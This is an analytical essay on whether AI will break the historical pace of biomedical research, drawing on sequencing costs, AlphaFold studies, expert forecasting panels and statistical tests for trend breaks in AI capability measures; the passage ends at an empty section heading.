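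The nuclear bomb used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used, so improving chemical explosives could never have produced the same result. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports that between 1916 and 2015, American syphilis deaths never fell suddenly by ten years' worth of progress. Doctors adopted penicillin quickly for syphilis, and historians often credit it with the steep fall in the disease during the 1940s. But the largest departure from the trend in deaths, a fall worth five years of progress, came in about 1940, before penicillin was widely available. As late as June 1942, the United States had only enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients.

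So something else must have started the decline. The US Surgeon General had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, with education, blood tests and treatment. Doctors also already had an effective treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, which reportedly cured over 90% of patients who finished it. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured.

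Penicillin treatment for syphilis took about eight days and cured around 85% of patients. If the two cure rates are comparable, which AI Impacts did not check, the old treatment cured about 23% of the patients who started it. Penicillin was therefore a huge improvement for patients, but it caused no abrupt drop in the death rate because deaths were already falling fast. AI Impacts studied only syphilis, so penicillin may have caused abrupt changes in the trends for other infections.

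An excellent medicine can therefore appear to leave the trend in the death rate unchanged. Without penicillin, the decline might have slowed, in which case the drug did much to sustain it.

### What cheap sequencing changed

The best record of a break in the cost trend of a biological tool comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the American sequencing centres it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series, and the rates in the table are calculated from its figures.

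| Period | Cost of a human genome | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 22% | 34 months |

In January 2008 the sequencing centres began reporting costs for a new generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. During the steep fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, no reported figure was more than about two years ahead of what would have been expected from the previous one, so this was a change of rate rather than a sudden jump. Someone who had checked the cost only in 2007 and 2011 would have concluded that it had jumped twelve years ahead.

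The faster fall in sequencing costs did not last. The cost reached $7,743 in October 2011, 12 years earlier than it would have at the 2001 to 2007 rate. By May 2022 this lead had shrunk to less than eight years, because the cost was falling more slowly than it had before the new machines arrived.

Newer prices come from companies that sell the machines. Illumina (2025) put its price at about $200 a genome. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026) reports that a rival, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome in February 2026. Ultima Genomics' *Whole genome sequencing* gives the lowest list price, $60. A fall from NHGRI's $562 in May 2022 to $60 would be about 40% a year, close to the rate before 2008. The true fall is probably smaller, because NHGRI's costs include labour, equipment and overheads, which a list price may leave out.

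Sequencing output clearly accelerated. NHGRI's 2002 sequencing budget of $199 million would have paid for about three human genomes at that year's cost. In 2020, a budget of $60 million would have paid for around 80,000.

Scientists also began to ask different questions. At first, the centres produced one reference genome per species, such as the chicken, the honeybee or the chimpanzee. As costs fell, they began comparing many people, first by sequencing selected parts of the genome in patients with cancer or inherited diseases. After 2015 they sequenced large numbers of whole human genomes to look for variants that contribute to common diseases. Cost alone would have ruled out such a project in 2001.

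The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 170,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, but the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has only about doubled since 2010. Genetics is unlikely to be the only cause of that increase.

One reason is that NHGRI's figures exclude the cost of assembling the sequence, finding variants and working out what those variants do. If this work cost $1,000 a genome, it would add almost nothing to a sequencing bill of $7 million, but it would make up 94% of the total when sequencing costs $60. Making sequencing free would then save only another 6%. After this analysis, researchers still have to find out whether a drug that acts on the affected gene helps patients.

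### What AlphaFold did to structural biology

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of what AI does to research, because it arrived suddenly. Structural biologists find the shapes of proteins by experiment, often by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. In July 2021 DeepMind released a free database of hundreds of thousands of shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2, and it has since grown to 200 million.

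Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the rate at which biologists solved protein structures by experiment hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. If predictions had replaced experiments, biologists should have solved fewer structures or turned to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. If predictions had made experiments much easier, biologists should have solved more.

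NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of the study, reports that publication rates in top general-interest journals also stayed stable. There was little sign of a shift toward proteins that are difficult for AlphaFold.

Biologists did use the predictions, though. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, they usually start from a rough guess at the shape, which they used to take from a similar solved protein. For proteins with no similar solved protein, the probability of using a starting guess rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of the study, more than half of the structures solved for such proteins relied on a guess from AlphaFold.

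AlphaFold therefore made a difficult step easier without raising total output. This fits the slow-steps argument well, since the likely explanation is that other steps limit the pace: someone still has to produce the protein, purify it and get it to form crystals. The study can't rule out that output would have fallen without AlphaFold. The number of experimental structures is also a narrow measure of AlphaFold's value, because it misses the large benefit to a biologist who can look up a predicted shape and never needs the experiment.

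A larger study, Innovation Growth Lab (2025), appears more favourable. It analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It linked 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly, and compared them with other structural biology and with other major advances of the same period. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the analysis suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that these are more likely to be unlike any known structure.

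Both results could be true. If AlphaFold users produced a tenth of all new structures and raised their output by 40%, the total would rise by only 4%, which is hard to see in noisy data. The 40% is also only a correlation, because ambitious laboratories with growing budgets may have adopted AlphaFold sooner and would have produced more anyway. Hill and Stein avoid this problem when they look at the whole field.

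Evidence of practical benefits is weaker. Google DeepMind points out that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical work in structural biology. But in Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, the researchers themselves call the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research only moderate and mixed. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods, and the study's cautious conclusion makes serious bias in DeepMind's favour less likely. Five years is also too short to judge the effect on medicines, since clinical trials take about seven years and the laboratory work before them several more.

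### More papers on fewer topics

AlphaFold is one tool in one field, but *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of AI across the natural sciences. It uses a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers had used AI, then compares scientists who used AI with those who did not. The AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

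Across science as a whole, however, the range of topics shrank by 4.6% with AI use, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. One plausible reason is that AI works best where plenty of data already exist, so it draws researchers toward established questions.

The threefold difference almost certainly exaggerates how much AI helped each scientist, because scientists with more money, students and technical skill are more likely to use AI. The fall in the range of topics is small and may have other causes too. If the fall is real, though, it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the harder-ideas argument, which is that better tools keep opening new fields full of easy problems. New fields open more slowly if the tools keep scientists in the old ones.

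Language models have had a more direct effect on writing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched three websites where scientists post early versions of papers for signs of AI-written text, and used these to identify authors who had adopted the models. These authors posted about a third more papers on the site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and over 50% more on the sites for biology and social science. They also cited a more varied literature, which is some evidence against narrowing. But polished writing no longer indicated good research, so readers and reviewers lost a quick way to sort a growing number of papers.

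Neither study measures how much scientists discovered. A biologist who writes up the same experiments as three papers instead of two publishes 50% more without discovering anything extra.

### When several tools arrive together

People choose sequencing and AlphaFold as examples because they are among the most dramatic advances in biology's recent history, so their effects on later research are probably larger than a typical new tool's. Both changed what scientists could study and how they worked, but neither sped up later results to a comparable degree. This is fairly good evidence that a leap in one tool seldom produces a similar leap at the end of the research process.

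Several tools together might do better, because a combination can break a trend even while each part improves steadily. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. In 1919, when one did, the average speed of the fastest crossing rose to about four times that of the best passenger ship. Grace explains that the record jumped because years of gradual gains in speed began to count only once aeroplanes had enough range.

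Autonomous laboratories may have a similar threshold. A robot that jams every night saves little labour, because someone has to be on call. If the robots, the planning software and the supply of DNA all become reliable enough to run for weeks unattended, the number of experiments per dollar could jump even though no single part improved suddenly.

Some breaks in the pace of biology have needed several tools. King attributes progress in predicting protein structures to three developments that reinforced one another: more computing power, more data on protein sequences and structures, and better learning algorithms. The fall in sequencing costs also depended on earlier work. The new machines read only short fragments, which researchers could arrange much more easily because the Human Genome Project had produced a reference genome to compare them with.

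In these cases, the combination broke a tool's earlier trend. The record for medicines is worse. In the 1980s and 1990s, drug companies adopted mass chemistry, robotic screening and molecular biology at about the same time, yet approvals per dollar kept falling. That is the closest precedent for AI, robots and DNA technology arriving together, and it is a reason to doubt that better laboratory tools alone will cause a break in medicines.

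It is a weaker precedent for Amodei's powerful AI, which would also make the decisions that scientists make now. No earlier instrument could choose a disease to study, notice that a test was misleading and design a better one. A large increase in the number of scientists would be a closer comparison. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the United States has raised its research effort 23-fold since the 1930s without faster economic growth, but this took about 70 years. No country has raised its research effort nearly that much within a decade.

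## What forecasters expect

Forecasting when AI will match the best researchers is different from forecasting how quickly doctors will then be able to cure more diseases. Someone could expect such AI by 2030 and still expect medicine to improve at its usual pace, or could think it is decades away but would transform medicine soon after.

Many of the best-documented forecasts about research come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

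The panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than Amodei expects powerful AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. If AGI is roughly what Amodei means by powerful AI, a 2050 arrival would put the end of his compressed century between 2055 and 2060.

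Such dates are not very stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It also warns that the answers can depend on how a question is worded and who is asked.

### AI-discovered drugs

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the public expected 15% and superforecasters 45%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting the 2040 share at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. None of these forecasts assumes rapid AI progress.

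AI's share of drug sales is a poor measure of the pace of drug development. If all drugs sell equally well, AI would have a 50% share whether it discovered 25 of the 50 new drugs in a year or added 50 to the 50 that companies would have found anyway. The total number of new drugs would stay the same in the first case and double in the second. Even if every AI-discovered drug were an addition, a 25% share would mean only a third more drugs, and a tenfold increase would require a 90% share.

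Panelists probably disagreed partly because they defined "AI-discovered drug" differently. Some with high forecasts expected AI to be a standard tool by 2040, in which case most new drugs might count. One with a low forecast asked whether older statistical methods count as AI. Others disagreed about how well the drugs perform in trials. Optimists pointed to high success rates in Phase I, while a sceptic replied that success rates for early AI drugs had fallen back to the average in Phase II.

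The 2040 forecast depends on discoveries that laboratories are making now or will make soon. Drug development takes about seven years on average, so a drug approved in 2040 would enter trials around 2033. The forecast of 5% by 2030 looks high for the same reason. Murphy and colleagues say the question counts only drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. That may exclude Takeda's psoriasis pill, which has already succeeded in Phase III and so was probably designed before then.

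Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites survey data suggesting that the number of new drug development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. A 10% rise over that time is 2 to 3% a year, which would be hard to tell from ordinary growth.

The 277 experts who answered the LEAP questions were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. They know about AI and its effects on the economy, but probably few of them have developed a drug. This makes it harder to tell whether the superforecasters, who were much more optimistic, saw something the experts missed or knew even less about clinical trials.

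### AI in scientific papers

Experts in the same survey estimated what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" by 2030, a label based mostly on the papers' abstracts. The median forecast was about 30%, up from about 3% in 2022, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 50%.

The panel expects the share to rise tenfold in eight years, or 33% a year. That is much faster than the 7% a year between 1985 and 2022, when the share grew about 14-fold. The difference from recent years is smaller, because much of the earlier growth came after 2015. Some panelists gave low numbers because they thought scientists would stop mentioning AI in abstracts, just as they no longer mention using a computer.

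This forecast is about the use of a tool, and use can spread without raising output, as it did when structural biologists adopted AlphaFold.

### Health if AI progress is rapid

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about health and wealth, first assuming that AI progress by 2030 was slow and then that it was rapid, however likely they thought each was. The table gives the median expert's forecasts from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

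| Measure | Level in 2023 | Forecast if AI progress is slow | Forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

Deaths would fall by an average of 1.5% a year with slow AI progress and 5.8% a year with rapid progress. Getting down to 500,000 deaths a year would take about 105 years at the slower rate and 27 years at the faster one. With rapid AI progress, deaths from these diseases would therefore fall about four times as fast, a substantial break from what the experts expect otherwise.

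Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of lower death rates in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those rates high. Several thought AI might reduce deaths mostly by making poor regions richer.

The forecast for life expectancy is much less dramatic. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the following 77 years, the median expert expects it to rise by 16 years with rapid AI progress and only 6 without it. Rapid progress would therefore do little more than continue the old trend, as we would expect if new ideas are getting harder to find. By contrast, Amodei thinks powerful AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years within a decade of its arrival.

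The panel expects a clearer break in economic growth if AI advances rapidly. In that case, the median expert forecast that advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. At 5%, an economy would double in 14 years instead of 35. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance that growth would be at least 10%.

### The dispute over "23%"

These conditional forecasts would be more useful if we knew how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. Its first survey seemed to measure this. In the original version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario, and a 28% chance of a "slow" one. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself.

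Critics pointed out that the panelists had forecast vote shares rather than probabilities. The institute had asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

For example, one expert might be certain that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios, so that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and the rest for "moderate". She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, which also averages to 23%. The original wording describes only the second expert's belief.

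When the institute announced its results, it left out the words "most closely" and reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself. But a panelist may choose the rapid scenario as the best of three imperfect matches even if AI has cured no cancers.

The institute accepted the criticism, and the corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but readers can no longer use it to weight the health forecasts, because multiplying the rapid scenario's life expectancy figure by 23% would treat a share of votes as a probability.

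### Three years of AI progress in one

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. Only 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters took part. They estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast.

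METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

A threefold acceleration on this measure would be very hard to achieve. Suppose computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 12-fold. Fitting three years of that growth into one would require a 1,728-fold increase (12 × 12 × 12). If computing power still grew only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 432-fold in a year instead of threefold. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, so most of the gain would have to come from software.

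| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration when told to assume that AI could do the month-long projects. The experts hardly changed theirs, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level. They put the chance above 50% only under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers.

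In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to AI being able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*. By the pilot's estimates, a threefold acceleration would be unlikely even if AI beat people at month-long projects, though those estimates assumed that AI would do so by 2027. Neither source includes a forecast of how much biology would speed up.

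The pilot also asked about effects on society, including the probability of four extreme events. These included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

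### Desk research first

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The report extends existing trends in computing power, investment and test scores to 2030, without assuming a break. Epoch expects "desk-based" research to gain first, particularly software and mathematics, because they need few physical experiments. Biologists would get better answers to their questions and more promising molecules, but experiments would improve less.

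Epoch thinks AI assistants will probably make scientists at least 10 to 20% more productive in work outside the laboratory. The figure comes from trials with software engineers who used AI tools from late 2023. In the 36-month biomedical project described earlier, a 20% gain would cut the 24 months of thinking and paperwork to 20 and make the whole project about 12% faster. That would be valuable across thousands of laboratories, but it is far from a break in the pace of research.

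Epoch thinks AI is unlikely to contribute to any drug on the market by 2030 under current rules. Drugs that regulators approve by then are already in development, so today's AI research will come too late for most of them. Takeda's psoriasis pill could soon prove this forecast wrong if regulators approve it and people accept that AI helped to discover it. But its approval would not contradict the point about timing, because the pill was already well into development.

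### How accurate have forecasters been?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter noted that 33% meant only five correct answers out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. The gain was therefore less abrupt than it looks, but the institute's earlier surveys also found forecasts that were too low on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

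The panel may have been too cautious about mathematical research as well. LEAP reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. About a year after the survey, OpenAI announced its solution to another, the Navier-Stokes problem. If the proof holds, an event that the experts thought unlikely by 2027 happened in 2026. One such event doesn't show that the 10% forecast was wrong, but it fits the pattern of overly cautious forecasts.

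A group with higher expectations of AI was better at predicting its test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions from 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. Half of these people expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
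| Software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Ordinary computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. Even those who expected very rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, which is evidence against the assumption that AI will spread slowly even if it improves quickly. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey.

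The same people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. But that rating is the company's judgement of how much its models could help someone do harm, not a measure of biological discovery.

Forecasters' errors on programming tests are only weak evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for medicine. A laboratory can test a new AI model within days, and scores rise fairly predictably with computing power. Life expectancy in 2100 also depends on clinical trials, hospitals, incomes and how people live. Forecasters who underestimate AI may also underestimate how much it will speed up the parts of biology where intelligence limits progress, but their errors on programming tests don't show how large those parts are.

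Forecasts of laboratory results are a better test, but rarer. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some before the randomised trial in which novices used language models for laboratory work. More such forecasts, for trials of drugs or autonomous laboratories, would build a forecasting record in biology to compare with the one for AI.

### AI as a forecaster of science

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether six AI models can predict scientific advances. Its benchmark, CUSP, is built from 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen, how and when.

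In one case, the models had to predict when someone would find a compound that strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 forecast November 2029, but the result appeared in December 2025.

A correct date scores 1, and the score falls by about 10% for each month of error. The models averaged 0.481 for advances in AI, 0.272 for biology and 0.286 for medicine. If every error in a field were the same size, these scores would correspond to errors of about 7 months in AI and 13 months in biology.

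Biology may therefore be harder to predict, but the difference may also come from how the advances were chosen. Many of the AI advances came from popular papers and public rankings, where a model can extend a visible trend. The biology advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, which favour surprising results. Overall, the models were right about half the time when asked whether an advance would happen, and always answering "no" would have done better.

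The models' dates were usually too late, but even an unbiased forecaster's dates would tend to be too late on CUSP, because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecasts for later advances could be at most about seven months too early, but they could be years too late. The late dates therefore don't by themselves show that science is moving faster than the models forecast.

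Wu and colleagues also tested people, but only on advances in AI. Given the same information, people predicted the dates of these advances better than GPT-4o, an older model, scoring 0.65 against 0.54. It is not known whether people are also better at predicting advances in biology.

### Where forecasters disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts within LEAP differed only slightly between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between individuals, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a central estimate.

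Conditional questions help show whether people disagree only about when advanced AI will arrive. If so, their forecasts should converge once they all assume that it has arrived. In the METR pilot, the experts and superforecasters converged on the chance of faster AI research, from 20% and 8% to 20.5% and 18%, but still disagreed about how it would affect the world. The superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and expected people to intervene. The groups also pictured different scenarios, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

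Even when told to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, the panel's median expert expected US life expectancy to be 95 in 2100. An earlier date for AGI would not bring that figure close to Amodei's 150. The larger disagreement is about how much capable AI can help patients, given the limits of clinical trials, hospitals and ageing bodies.

Most of these questions don't separate progress in the laboratory from progress in the clinic. Life expectancy could rise less than hoped because AI finds few good drugs, because trials take too long, or because people can't afford the treatments. A forecaster who expects 95 years might hold any of these views. Researchers could find out which view members of the same panel hold by asking them how many drugs regulators will approve each year, and how long the trials will take, with and without rapid AI progress.

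## Which observations would tell a break from a continued trend

A break in the pace of research should appear in measures such as the cost of an experiment well before forecasts for 2050 or 2100 can be checked. To recognise it, researchers need a long record of the measure and a rule for deciding when new readings no longer fit the old trend.

### Fitting one line or two

A measure that grows by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whose slope shows the growth rate. To test for a break, a researcher fits one line to the whole record, then fits separate lines before and after a chosen date. If the later line is steeper, growth has become faster. If it starts well above the point where the earlier line ended, there was a jump. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can follow random ups and downs more closely. The better fit is therefore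 evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose a field's output has been doubling every 10 years and begins to double every 5. In natural logarithms, the slope rises from 0.069 to 0.139 a year. Suppose also that each yearly reading misses the true line by about 10%, and that one year's error has nothing to do with the next year's. The uncertainty in a slope fitted to n yearly readings is then

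standard error = 0.10 ÷ √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With four readings after the break, the standard error is 0.045, so the gap of 0.069 between the old and new slopes is 1.5 standard errors. With five readings, the gap is 2.2 standard errors. Researchers commonly require a gap of at least two standard errors, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty, so five years of data are just enough. Even then, the chance of detecting the break is only about 57%, because noise is as likely to narrow the measured gap as to widen it. A sixth reading raises the chance to about 80%.

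Detecting a larger break takes far fewer yearly readings. The table shows how many are needed for the expected gap to reach two standard errors.

| New doubling time (the old one was 10 years) | Readings needed with 10% noise | Readings needed with 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 12 | 19 |
| 5 years | 5 | 8 |
| 3 years | 3 | 5 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts for biology. A speed-up that large would be obvious within about two years of starting to affect a measure with a good record. A modest acceleration could go unnoticed for more than a decade.

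Detecting a break in real data usually takes longer than the table suggests, partly because nobody knows the old slope exactly. If the old slope is also estimated from only five noisy readings, detecting the break in the example takes nine readings after it instead of five. Errors also tend to persist. A field that receives a large new grant programme may stay above its trend for years, which looks like faster growth. If every 10% shock were permanent, it would take about nine years to tell the two growth rates apart.

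The date of the break is often unknown too. A researcher who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking one is more likely to find a large gap by chance. Statisticians therefore require a larger gap, often about three standard errors, which takes seven readings in the example. Another safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a model for each extra number it has to estimate. A bent line needs two more numbers than a straight one, the date of the bend and the new slope. With 20 readings, the bent line scores better only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 26%.

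### The break in AI capability

AI capability is a good current example because there are hundreds of dated test results and a break appears in more than one measure. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

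Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and measured how well each curve predicted later scores. They then added the next data point and repeated the process. A curve that only follows the noise in earlier scores will predict later ones poorly, even if it fits the earlier scores well.

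On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted the scores best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so AI capability seems to have both jumped and begun to grow faster. However, several curves that bend steadily upward also predicted the scores well. The data are therefore good evidence of some break, but they don't rule out self-reinforcing growth.

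The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Its results begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The estimate of the 2024 break is less precise than "90% in April" suggests. OpenAI's o1-preview, usually considered the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024, five months after the fitted date. If reasoning models caused the break, either the fitted date is wrong or something else also contributed. The earlier slope is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's score from March 2023 at 126, with a range of 115 to 133 that spans more than two years of progress at the old rate.

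The index's scale is another difficulty. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Epoch fixes two AI models at 130 and 150 and measures all others relative to them. The statistical model behind the index determines whether a 10-point gain near the top is as much progress as one near the bottom. A different statistical model could stretch or compress the top of the scale, which would change the apparent acceleration. Time horizons don't have this problem, since an hour of work has a meaning outside the index. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that AI companies train their models to do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

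### Start dates and ceilings

The trend in AI time horizons depends heavily on the start date. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, enough to multiply the time horizon by about 4 in a year. For models since 2024, the doubling time is only 89 days, which would multiply it by about 17. Globaia shows 129 days for the data since 2023, which would multiply it by about 7. A tenfold gain next year would therefore look like a break from the trend since 2019 but a slowdown from the trend since 2024.

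METR also has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. By April 2026 the best time horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, the top of the estimate's range was over 20 hours. METR thought that upper figure was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This measure therefore couldn't show whether the growth of time horizons sped up again in 2026.

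Epoch's index has more room to rise, because it combines tests of different difficulty. Globaia puts the index's best score at 174, reached by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Globaia asks whether the latest rise is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, but a single reading isn't enough to tell. AI Impacts assumes a new, faster trend only after two readings in a row have departed from the old one.

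None of this is yet a break in the pace of research. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. They measure what AI can do, not the number of experiments, discoveries or medicines.

### Measures that mislead

The choice of measure matters even when the statistics are sound. Testing 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false break. The AI Impacts team avoided measures contrived to contain a jump. One example it gave is the rate of seltzer deliveries to a researcher's street, which rose when her household found the cheapest shop.

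More sensible measures can also conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a time horizon of nearly five hours for tasks it completed half the time. For tasks it completed 80% of the time, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each accurately quote the figure that supports their view, so they would have to agree on a success rate before the results came out.

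A test with a maximum score can hide a break. Suppose a model gets 60% of the answers right and each new version halves the number of errors. The next four versions will score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, which looks like a slowdown even though errors are falling at the same rate. Switching to a harder test solves this but leaves no past trend to compare the new scores with. Similarly, Globaia had to replace its main chart in November 2026 because a new version of the index it had been using scored only the newest models.

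Paper counts are especially easy to misread now that AI can write much of a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that biologists who adopted language models posted 50% more papers. If a whole field did the same, and its output had been growing by 4% a year, the increase would look like ten years of progress. It would be better to count only findings that another laboratory had repeated, although that count would be available years later.

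Surveys of researchers are quick but unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's surveys for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

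### Who found the enzymes?

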